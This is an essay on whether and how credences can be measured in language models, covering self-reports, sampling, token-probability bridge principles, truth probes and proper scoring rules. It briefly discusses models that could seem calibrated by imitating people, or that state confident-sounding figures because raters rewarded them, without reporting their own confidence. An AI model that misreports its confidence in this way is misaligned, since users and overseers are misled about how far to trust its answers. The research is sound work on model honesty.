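# Measuring partial belief in AI systems: scoring rules, bets and preferences

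## What a degree of belief is and why it is hard to measure in a language model

A degree of belief is a number that represents how confident someone is that a proposition is true. Philosophers also call it partial belief, subjective probability or credence, and put it on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). For example, someone with credence 0.25 that it will rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of rain (Chalmers, 2025, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*).

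Researchers who test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now routinely attribute credences to them. They ask a model how sure it is, or read a probability off its output, and report, for example, that the model is 70% confident of its answer. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that most of these researchers mean this literally and think that their experiments measure a fact about how confident the model is. Keeling and Street find it plausible but unproven that such facts exist, and they doubt that the usual experiments would reveal them.

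### Credence in a decision

Credences matter because they affect decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6, and each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how much she values it.

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) | Expected utility |
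|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by her credence in each. Taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 compared with 4.

Now suppose she minds getting wet less. Getting wet is worth 2 to her, staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 4, and staying dry without one is worth 8. She still ranks the outcomes in the same order, and her credence in rain is still 0.6. But taking the umbrella now has expected utility 4, and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

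If p is her credence in rain, leaving the umbrella is worth 10 × (1 − p) with the first set of utilities, which falls below 5, the value of taking it, once p passes 0.5. With the second set, leaving it is worth 8 − 6p, which falls below the 4 she gets from taking it only once p passes two thirds. These two values of p are her decision thresholds, the credences above which she takes the umbrella, and 0.6 lies between them. The threshold depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities, not just on the ranking of outcomes. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so doubling every utility, or adding 7 to each, would change no decision.

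### Accuracy, calibration, coherence and credence

The claim that a model "knows how sure it is" runs together several properties that can come apart.

Accuracy concerns the answers themselves, and is simply how often they are right. Calibration concerns the confidence that comes with them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, use the standard definition: a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, a share p of the answers to which it assigns probability p is correct. So a model that gets 21% of its sums right, and attaches "21%" to every one of them, is a dreadful calculator with perfect calibration. (It is also no help to anyone who wants to pick out the good answers.)

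An agent's credences are coherent if together they obey the laws of probability, and we can check this without knowing which of the agent's beliefs are true. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain are incoherent, because the two must add up to 1. Someone who is 99% sure that the Moon is made of cheese and 1% sure that it is not has coherent credences, even though the first is far too high.

A reported number may not be the agent's own credence, even if it is well calibrated. Suppose a weather forecaster is well calibrated, so that it rains on 70% of the days for which she announces 70%. Her apprentice reads out her figures on the radio each morning. Today he reads out "70%" even though he privately expects a dry day. His announcements have exactly her calibration, and are coherent if hers are, but the 70% is not his credence. A script that copied her figures onto a website would have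 the same calibration without having any beliefs.

Lin and colleagues raise the possibility that a language model could become well calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without having that person's beliefs, which they count as a kind of dishonesty. They also have a reason to think that GPT-3, the OpenAI model they studied, was doing something else. GPT-3 beat most people on a computer security quiz and did much worse than people on questions such as 2 × 3 × 7, so confidence copied from people would have been too low on the quiz and too high on the arithmetic. This is a good argument where a model's abilities differ sharply from those of the people it might be imitating. It seems much weaker for tasks such as election forecasting, where a model may have learnt both the facts and how confident to be from the same commentators.

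Calibration also differs from credence, which is an attitude to a single proposition. When Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, they set the target confidence for each answer to the model's average success rate on that type of sum. They concede that this could put a low confidence on "10 × 10 = 100" merely because GPT-3 did badly on most two-digit multiplications. A confidence figure can therefore be well calibrated across a batch of answers and still be wrong about how confident the model is in a particular answer.

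### How a language model produces its answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, called an output probability. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) gives the example "The cat sat on the", after which "mat", "banana" and "aardvark" each get some probability. To produce a reply, the software picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same question can get the answer "75%" on one run and "85%" on the next.

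The user can sharpen or flatten the lottery through a setting called temperature. Before it outputs probabilities, the model computes a raw score x for each token, and the last step converts scores into probabilities at temperature T:

probability of token k = exp(x(k)/T) ÷ [exp(x(1)/T) + … + exp(x(N)/T)]

If a model's vocabulary contains only "Yes", with score 2, and "No", with score 1, then "Yes" gets a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. The model's parameters, the internal numbers set by training, are the same in all three cases.

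The model can take into account only what fits in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once. That text includes its instructions, the question, the conversation so far and its own earlier words.

Training has two main phases. In the first, developers feed the model large amounts of existing text and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this phase rewards plausible continuations and does not directly reward truth. In the second phase, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and further training, commonly by reinforcement learning, makes highly rated kinds of response more likely.

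A model might output "I am 90% sure" because people often write that phrase in similar contexts, because raters liked answers that sounded confident, or because the figure depends on an internal state that tracks how likely the answer is to be right. The output looks like a report of a credence only in the last case. Output probabilities don't solve this problem, because they apply to tokens rather than claims. If the model could phrase a claim in fifty ways, each phrasing may have a low probability even if the model firmly believes the claim, if it has beliefs at all.

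### Two readings of credence

Whether a model can have a credence depends on what a credence is, and Keeling and Street distinguish two traditions. Mentalists think credences are real psychological states that, together with utilities, cause an agent's actions. On this view, the walker's 0.6 is something in her head that helps cause her to reach for the umbrella. Behaviourists think credences are a formal construct that a theorist derives from an agent's choices. On their view, the walker has credence 0.6 if her choices match those of someone who maximises expected utility with that number, whatever goes on inside her. Economists have mostly taken the behaviourist approach, following the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved that sufficiently orderly preferences can always be described this way.

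The two camps ask for different evidence. A mentalist wants to find the inner state and show that it affects what the system does. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of AI systems, have come closest to this with small models in artificial settings. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The researchers trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and it was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model might not have used the information the probe read, so the researchers also changed the activity directly. Chalmers recounts that when they replaced the pattern for a black tile on a square with the pattern for a white one, the model's moves changed to suit a white tile.

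That is strong evidence of an internal state that both tracks the board and guides behaviour. It is weaker evidence of credence, since whether a square is black, white or empty is not a matter of degree. Keeling and Street make this point about the similar finding that probes can tell true sentences from false ones better than chance. A representation of truth need not include a measure of how confident the model is. They add that such a probe could in principle be picking up desires, if the strength of the model's desires happened to correlate with truth. This sounds far-fetched, but it is fair to say that a correlation with truth does not identify the attitude behind it.

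A behaviourist looks instead for consistent choices. The model should take the gamble at generous odds, refuse it at poor ones, and switch at about the same odds when the stakes or the subject change. Keeling and Street observe that researchers who attribute credences to models rarely cite such evidence. These researchers cite the model's reports, or how often it repeats an answer, and say that the resulting figures offer insight into how the model processes a question. Keeling and Street conclude that the researchers must be mentalists, since a construct derived from choices could not give such insight. I think this is right about what the researchers mean, but it leaves open what they ought to measure.

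The disagreement matters most when behaviour is erratic. Suppose a model accepts a bet in one wording and refuses the same bet in another. A strict behaviourist has to say that no single credence explains both choices, while a mentalist can reply that the credence is steady and that something between it and the output is noisy. They also disagree about a system whose choices all fit one probability perfectly but which has nothing inside it that works like a probability. The behaviourist would say that this system has a credence, and the mentalist would say that it doesn't.

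According to Goldstein and Levinstein, nearly every theory explains belief and desire in terms of both internal representations and dispositions to act. They think the evidence that language models have internal representations is quite strong, and the evidence on dispositions to act is suggestive but inconclusive.

### Quasi-belief

Disputes about whether a machine can really believe anything often distract from more tractable questions, such as which answer a model will act on. To set these disputes aside, Chalmers describes models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system quasi-believes a proposition if its behaviour can be interpreted, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes it. Some philosophers offer the same condition as a theory of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define the new word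 and takes no position on real belief. If a model quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful, and quasi-desires to be helpful, then other things being equal it will give that solution. Researchers can test this prediction without first settling what minds are.

One worry is that the notion applies too easily. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, remarks that ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about them. He feels a difference in kind between ELIZA and a modern model, and thinks philosophers will eventually have to say which systems have the real thing. ELIZA is less of a problem for degrees of belief than it seems. To interpret a system as having credence 0.7 rather than 0.5, an observer needs behaviour that would differ between the two, such as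 a bet that it takes at one price and declines at another, and ELIZA's canned replies include no such behaviour.

Much also depends on what counts as an "appropriate scheme". Wilder notes in a 2026 essay on the psychology of language models that any behaviour makes sense given sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. An interpretation therefore has content only when judged against some standard of what a reasonable agent would believe and do in the circumstances, even though neither people nor models fully meet such a standard. Interpretation also requires that behaviour in one situation be informative about behaviour in another.

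Measuring belief from behaviour also requires deciding whose behaviour counts. Wilder lists the bare model, the model plus its standing instructions, and the model plus a whole conversation as candidates. Chalmers favours something close to the last, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. We can call this an instance, meaning a model together with the text in its context window at a given moment. If two instances of one model choose differently, they may be a single incoherent believer or two quasi-believers who disagree.

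### Choices depend on preferences too

Suppose an observer sees the walker leave without her umbrella and wants to infer the walker's credence in rain. That credence is at most 0.5 if the walker has the first set of utilities, but it could be as high as two thirds if she has the second. The observer cannot tell which set she has, because a low credence in rain and a mild dislike of getting wet lead to the same act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) attributes a general version of this point to many philosophers who identify beliefs with dispositions. They hold that nobody can specify what a belief disposes an agent to do without mentioning the agent's desires, or vice versa.

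Observers can often guess what a person wants, since most walkers dislike being soaked and most gamblers prefer more money to less. They have much less basis for guessing what a language model wants. If a model declines to answer a medical question, it may have low credence in its best answer, or it may have high credence but a strong aversion to being wrong about medicine, acquired when raters punished errors. Its developers know what they rewarded in training, but the model does not necessarily value what was rewarded, and a new instruction in the context window may change what it pursues. An experimenter can offer ten points for a right answer and deduct ten for a wrong one, but she still has to find out how much the model values a point, if at all.

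## Reading confidence from reports, repeated answers and token probabilities

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown preferences by ignoring a model's choices and reading its confidence directly from its output. Keeling and Street sort the usual methods into three groups and illustrate them with the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. A researcher types "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the model outputs "75%", and the researcher records a credence of 0.75. She assumes that the model has a credence and that the process generating its text makes the reported number match that credence.

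She could instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. If the model names Fincher in 95 runs out of 100, she infers a credence of about 0.95. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, she infers 0.4. This assumes that how often a model gives an answer matches its confidence in that answer. But a person who is 60% sure it was Fincher will say "Fincher" every time you ask for her best answer.

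Researchers who can see a model's output probabilities can use a quicker method. They enter "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and treat the probability of "True" as the model's credence. This assumes that the model's probability of answering "True" equals its credence in the claim.

The three methods overlap more than they seem to. Under plain random sampling, the share of runs in which a model gives a particular one-token answer approaches that token's output probability as the number of runs grows. Counting answers is therefore a slow way to estimate a number the software has already computed. A reported "75%" is also one sample from the model's distribution over possible outputs, so agreement between the methods is only weak evidence that they measure a credence.

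### Literal confidence

Keeling and Street argue against two non-literal readings of researchers' claims that a model is confident. On the first, "the model is 75% confident" is shorthand for a claim about which token is likely to come next. But researchers also ascribe confidence about film directors and the validity of arguments, which are not facts about tokens. On the second, the claim describes a number that engineers have trained the model to emit as a guide to how far users should trust the answer, whether or not the model believes anything. Keeling and Street reply that this doesn't fit the researchers' stated aim, which is usually to build honest systems. They quote Kadavath and colleagues, who want models to evaluate their own confidence faithfully. Lin and colleagues' worry about a model imitating a calibrated person also makes sense only if imitating confidence differs from having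 it.

Keeling and Street allow that some researchers may use "confidence" to mean only a useful number. Those researchers can ignore the rest of the argument, since a well-calibrated number is helpful whatever produces it.

The argument that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is an inference to the best explanation. Some models can follow text commands such as "move left" through a simulated environment and then describe its layout. Credences about where things are would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task. Keeling and Street think nobody has shown that credences are the better explanation. They give no weight to a model's own claims to be confident, because training on human text would produce such claims whether or not the model had credences.

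Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if its internal picture of the world is accurate. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of such a model are defective only when they predict text badly, so they are not beliefs. Later training that rewards truthful answers can turn them into beliefs by making truth part of their purpose. If so, two models with identical output probabilities could differ in whether they have credences, because their developers trained them differently.

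### Temperature and sampling

Keeling and Street argue that if models have credences, these should be encoded in the model's parameters, while the frequency of its answers also depends on settings that the user controls, such as temperature. In the earlier example with only two possible tokens, a researcher who counted answers over 100 runs would expect about 73 yes answers at temperature 1, 88 at temperature 0.5 and 62 at temperature 2, and would therefore assign the same model three different credences.

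Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold p. With p at 0.7 and temperature at 1, that set contains only "Yes" in this example, so every sampled answer is "Yes" and the model appears certain.

Keeling and Street suggest setting both temperature and p to 1. This choice is less arbitrary than others because it leaves the probabilities as training made them. They think it removes the distortion but doesn't explain why the frequency of an answer should match a credence.

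Temperature 1 also suits some models better than others. It is a natural choice for a model that has only learnt to predict text, because it reproduces the distribution the model learnt. A chatbot's second phase of training alters that distribution, and may make "Yes" more probable without changing how the model represents the facts.

### From token probabilities to credences

Anyone who wants to get from the probability of a token to a credence in a proposition needs a rule. Keeling and Street call such a rule a bridge principle and consider three. Suppose that a model, given the prompt "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", has these (invented) output probabilities:

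| Token | Output probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "yes" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.20 |
| "probably" | 0.15 |
| "triangle" | 0.05 |

The simple bridge principle equates the model's credence in a proposition X with the probability of one token:

cr(X) = p("Yes" | prompt)

This gives a credence of 0.50. But "yes" means the same as "Yes", and the model's confidence about Fincher can't depend on capitalization. "Sure" and "absolutely" would raise the same problem.

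The additive bridge principle therefore adds up every token that means yes:

cr(X) = sum of p(t | prompt) over all tokens t that mean "Yes"

The credence is now 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60. If we treat denial in the same way, the model's credence that Fincher did not direct the film is 0.20. These two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.80. Part of the missing probability is on the irrelevant token "triangle". Real models also give some probability to irrelevant tokens, so the shortfall isn't specific to this example.

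The normalised bridge principle leaves out everything except affirmations and denials:

cr(X) = (total for "Yes" tokens) ÷ (total for "Yes" tokens + total for "No" tokens)

That makes the credence 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The formula leaves out "triangle" because it expresses no view about the question, but it also leaves out "probably", which does express a view. If a model gave "probably" a probability of 0.90 and gave "Yes" and "No" 0.05 each, the normalised principle would assign the model a credence of 0.5, although nearly all the probability is on a word that leans towards yes.

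One repair is to give each word a value, say 1 for "Yes", 0.7 for "probably" and 0 for "No", and take the weighted average. In the original example this gives (0.60 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.7) ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. Keeling and Street object that this involves two scales, one for how probable a word is and another for how much confidence it expresses, with no obvious way to combine them. Averaging gives the same score to a model that always answers "probably" and one that answers "Yes" in 70% of runs and "No" in the other 30%. The first looks steadily unsure and the second erratic, so it is far from clear that they have the same credence.

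A model's output probabilities can also differ between two questions that mean the same thing, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight ..." Any bridge principle therefore has to favour one wording or combine several. Researchers could average over many paraphrases, but Keeling and Street would ask why that average should track the model's credence.

Hofweber and colleagues are more optimistic about token probabilities. They propose an account of credence, based on what they call the Minimal Assent Connection, that determines strength of belief from a model's next-token probabilities alone. Any such account must still specify which tokens count as assent and what to do when two wordings of a question give different results.

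### Noisy evidence

The counterexamples to the bridge principles refute only the claim that a model has credence c exactly when some output equals c. Outputs may still carry information about credences. We can measure temperature by the height of the mercury in a thermometer, even though that height isn't the temperature and depends on how wide the manufacturer made the tube.

Keeling and Street accept some of this. They say that a person's credence may dispose her to report figures in the right region even if any single report is unreliable, and they leave open that repeated answers from a model could work the same way. They object that nobody has described a mechanism that would make this happen. It is reasonable to want one, but we can often establish that an instrument is informative before we understand why.

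How much a noisy indicator helps depends on the noise, and sampling error shrinks with repetition. If a model says yes with probability 0.75, the share of yes answers will typically be off by about four percentage points over 100 runs and about half a point over 10,000. So the randomness of a single report is a weak objection if the question can be asked many times.

Repeating a question doesn't remove the effect of temperature, which shifts every run in the same direction. A researcher can still compare questions at a fixed temperature. If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, a different temperature changes the probabilities of "Yes" but doesn't reverse their order across questions. Rewording is a bigger problem because it may raise the probability on one question and lower it on another.

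People can check a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, but they have no equivalent check for credence. Comparing a model's reports with the facts shows whether the reports are accurate, but not whether they match the model's credences, because a model could be sincerely confident and wrong. Credences are supposed to guide decisions, so a better check would be to see how well a reported number predicts the model's decisions across many cases. Another would be to look for a matching state inside the model.

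### Reading truth from internal activity

A probe uses a model's internal state instead of its words. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a probe designed by Azaria and Mitchell and tested it on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters. The model processes text through 60 layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers. They gave it true and false statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". For each statement, they took the numbers for the final word at a late layer, because information in such models flows only forwards and so only the final word can reflect the whole sentence. They then trained a small network to turn these numbers into a probability that the statement was true.

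They trained the probes on some topics and tested them on another to see whether the probes had learned to detect truth in general. Accuracy at the last layer ranged from 72% on animals and companies to 97% on capital cities, although the capitals overlapped heavily with the training data on cities. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

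| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, training without negations | Negated facts, training with the original facts and other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

The last column is the most damaging, because those probes did little better than guessing even though they had been trained on affirmative versions of the test statements and on hundreds of negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learnt some feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not elsewhere.

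They also think more data might not solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of, and most of these are also widely believed and found in textbooks. So a probe that detected whether a statement is commonly believed would score just as well in training as one that detected whether it is true.

Even a probe that does find truth may not measure the language model's confidence, because its training penalises only the probe for inaccurate probabilities. Suppose the model's internal activity registers only whether a sentence looks familiar, and 80% of the familiar-looking sentences in the probe's training set are true. The probe will learn to output 0.8 for each of them because of the make-up of that training set, even if the model isn't 80% confident in any of them.

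Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels with contrast-consistent search. Their probe assigns probabilities to a statement and its negation, and training penalizes it when the two don't add up to 1. A second penalty, equal to the square of the smaller probability, keeps it from assigning 0.5 to everything. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on LLaMA 30b, the probes satisfied the training conditions almost perfectly but were only 50% to 57% accurate.

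A probe could pass the coherence test without tracking truth. It could instead track whether a statement is "true and commonly believed", because the probability that it is and the probability that it isn't add up to 1. The second penalty also makes the method useless for measuring degrees of belief. A probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 gets a penalty of 0.16, and one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 gets 0.0001, so training pushes the outputs toward 0 and 1 however unsure the model is.

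Later probes have done better. *Truth is Universal*, which takes up the failure on negations, reports a classifier that separates simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The earlier failure therefore looks like a defect in particular probes and gives little reason to think that models don't represent truth. Even so, a probe that sorts truths from falsehoods still doesn't measure degrees of confidence. (Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed four criteria that an internal state should meet before it counts as a belief.)

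### Planted errors

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) compared what probes can detect with what models output. They built 1,400 worked arithmetic problems of two to four steps and planted a wrong intermediate answer in 900 of them, for instance by adding one to the right number or multiplying it by ten. They gave the problems to five variants of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and trained probes to tell the problems with planted errors from the rest.

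AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen corrupted problem a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probes' AUROC was above 0.98 for every variant and above 0.91 on types of error missing from their training. But the same probes did about as well as guessing when predicting whether the planted error would spoil the final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

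The models' stated confidence was no better. When asked for a score, their answers collapsed to two extreme values, and the models were wrong about equally often at both. When not asked for a score, the four standard variants did not hedge in any of the 258 outputs examined per variant.

Saying that the model "knows" about the error may overstate this result. Goel and colleagues claim only that the error can be decoded from the model's activity, not that the model uses this information. When they made a model redo the corrupted step, the share of problems that set off the probe fell from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy didn't improve to match. So whatever the probe detects may not be what causes the wrong answers. A signal that an earlier step contains an error is also different from a degree of confidence in the final answer. The models were weak, solving at most 31% of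 the problems without planted errors, so the result may not carry over to much more capable ones.

### Confidence and commitment

Larger models' stated confidence does carry information, though perhaps not mainly about whether their answers are correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a two-stage experiment on eight models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 3. In the first stage, a model answered a question and rated its confidence, without any hint of the second stage. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or to abstain and say "I don't know".

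Kumaran then measured how well the earlier confidence rating separated right answers from wrong ones, and commitments from abstentions. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, its AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for separating commitments from abstentions. The output probabilities of the answer options showed no reliable gap between the two tasks. In the four models that answered without first writing out their reasoning, these probabilities also predicted correctness better, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for ratings on a scale of verbal labels.

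The gap alone proves little, because it would appear even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of whether the answer is right and the model abstained whenever that estimate fell below some threshold. The estimate would then predict abstention very well and correctness less well, because the model would use it to decide when to abstain. Kumaran accounts for this by statistically removing from the ratings everything they share with the output probabilities. If the ratings were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should be noise. In the models that answered directly, it still predicted abstention, with a median score of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49.

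This test assumes that the output probabilities capture nearly all the information about truth that the ratings contain. That seems reasonable for models that answer directly, but it is doubtful for models that reason first, whose ratings tracked correctness better than their output probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

Kumaran also studied the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. A probe applied just after the model had answered, before it was told that it could abstain, predicted whether it would later abstain with a score of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with a score of only 0.66. To test for a causal effect, Kumaran found the direction in the model's internal activity that distinguished high ratings from low ones, and removed the part it shared with the output probabilities. Shifting the activity towards low confidence along this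 direction made the model abstain more often. Shifting it the other way had a smaller effect, possibly because the model already rarely abstained.

This is some of the best evidence so far that a model's confidence reports are connected to something that affects its behaviour, and it supports the view that the reports are noisy evidence of an internal state. Kumaran also finds that the reports still distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than chance. It is less clear that the state is a credence, because credences come in degrees and the internal signal for the decision was close to all-or-nothing, with one cluster of cases for committing and another for abstaining.

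On a mentalist view, the reports could still express credences even though they track action better than truth. Credences are supposed to guide action, and a badly informed agent's credences will be a poor guide to the facts. As Kumaran says, an estimate can be a genuine expression of confidence without being well calibrated. But readiness to commit also depends on preferences. If we asked the walker from the umbrella example how ready she was to leave the umbrella at home, her answer would predict what she did better than it predicted the weather, but it would combine her credence in rain with her dislike of getting wet.

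Kumaran's data suggest that something besides confidence affects whether the models abstain. The standard instructions for the second stage included a warning to be cautious, and without it the models abstained less often. The warning can't have changed the confidence ratings, because those came from the first stage, which didn't mention abstaining. A shift in the decision threshold would explain the difference in abstention. But the ratings may also include some reluctance to be wrong. An experimenter could test for this by changing the penalty for a wrong answer before asking for the rating, keeping the evidence the same, and seeing whether the rating changes.

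## Proper scoring rules: rewarding a forecaster for reporting its credence

A model's stated confidence may differ from its credence because the model has no reason to report its credence. Similarly, a human expert may round her figure, or exaggerate it to sound authoritative, if she faces no penalty for doing so. One remedy is to pay her according to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which she earns the most on average by reporting her actual credence.

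### Proper and improper rules

A scoring rule S(q, a) gives a number for each reported probability q and outcome a, where a is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Here the number is a loss, so lower is better. A forecaster with credence p who reports q expects a loss of

p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0)

The rule is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than q = p, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss.

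The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known example in 1950, in a paper on checking weather forecasts. The Brier loss is the squared distance between the report and the outcome, (a − q)². Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest only when q = p, so the Brier rule is strictly proper.

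Under the logarithmic rule, the loss is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope with respect to q is (q − p) ÷ [q(1 − q)]. The slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the expected loss is lowest only at q = p. This rule is therefore strictly proper too.

Absolute error, the plain distance between report and outcome, looks just as reasonable but is improper. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p), which is a straight line in q. If p is above 0.5 the line slopes downwards, and the best report is 1. Someone with credence 0.7 in rain would face these expected losses:

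| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules, both proper, differ most for reported probabilities near 0 and 1. If a forecaster reports 0 for something that then happens, the Brier loss is 1, the worst possible, but the logarithmic loss is infinite.

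In 1971, Leonard Savage wrote about scoring rules as a way to elicit a person's own probabilities. His theorem about orderly preferences also underlies the behaviourist reading of credence. Researchers who apply scoring rules to language models usually cite a 2007 article by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery for the general theory.

### Risk aversion

The proofs assume that the forecaster wants to minimise her expected loss, but a forecaster who works for money may have other preferences. Suppose she has credence 0.7 in rain and earns $100 × (1 − Brier loss). If she reports 0.7, she gets $91 if it rains and $51 if it doesn't. If she reports 0.65, she gets $87.75 if it rains and $57.75 if it doesn't. The honest report pays slightly more on average, $79 compared with $78.75, but reporting 0.65 is safer, so she may prefer it.

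If her utility is the square root of the money she receives, a standard way to represent risk aversion, her best report is about 0.65 when her credence is 0.7 and about 0.83 when it is 0.9. An observer who sees "0.65" can't tell whether she is risk-neutral with credence 0.65 or risk-averse with credence 0.7. As in the umbrella problem, her report depends on her preferences as well as her credence.

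Hossain and Okui (2009), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation*, solve the problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. The forecaster reports q, and the experimenter observes the outcome and draws a random number between 0 and 1. The forecaster wins the prize if her Brier loss is smaller than that number, so her chance of winning is 1 minus her loss. Her expected utility is

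u(nothing) + [u(prize) − u(nothing)] × [1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²]

As long as she prefers the prize to nothing, the first bracket is a positive constant, so she does best by choosing q = p. The shape of her utility function no longer matters, because she can receive only two amounts. If her credence is 0.7, she has a 79% chance of winning if she reports 0.7, 75% if she reports 0.5 and 70% if she reports 1.

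The rule still requires her to have no other stake in the outcome. Suppose she is a farmer who will be short of money if it stays dry, so the prize is worth twice as much to her in dry weather. If her credence in rain is 0.7, her best report is 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 2 × 0.3), or about 0.54. Hossain and Okui acknowledge this limitation and cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can avoid it unless the experimenter fully knows the agent's utilities. The limitation could matter for language models, because a model asked how likely its own answer is to be right may have a stake in being right, if it has preferences at all.

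### How people respond to the binarised rule

Participants in Hossain and Okui's experiment used both the binarised rule and the ordinary quadratic rule, and reported probabilities closer to the correct ones under the binarised rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, obtained the same result when each participant used only one rule.

Doing better than the quadratic rule is a modest achievement, however, and a later experiment gave much less encouraging results. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told students the probability that a computer had selected a red urn rather than a blue one, and asked them to report the chance of red. The researchers therefore knew what an honest report would be. The students could win $8, with chances set by the binarised rule:

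| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance when red has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |

Some students saw these winning chances for every report they considered, and were told that honesty maximised their overall chance of winning. They misreported often, and their errors were biased towards 0.5. Students who had no numerical information about the incentives misreported much less and showed no systematic bias. A third group learnt the winning chances gradually, through feedback after each round. They started out about as honest as the uninformed students and ended up about as inaccurate as the fully informed ones. In an earlier version of the study, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), the error rate with full information was above 40%,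 and only 15% of participants consistently reported the truth.

The table suggests why. Moving from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the chance of winning on blue by 15 percentage points and lowers it on red by only 5. Blue is unlikely enough that the move is still a mistake, but it lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point. Danz and colleagues also showed people the pairs of winning chances as plain lotteries, without asking for any belief, and most failed to pick the best pair. When people had a calculator that worked out the overall chance, their reports no longer shifted towards the centre, though many were still wrong.

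The bias towards the centre can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Only when participants lacked numerical information about the incentives were men more overconfident than women, as in the original experiment. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa's *Replication Report* confirmed the bias using the original data, so it supports the analysis but doesn't show that other people would behave the same way.

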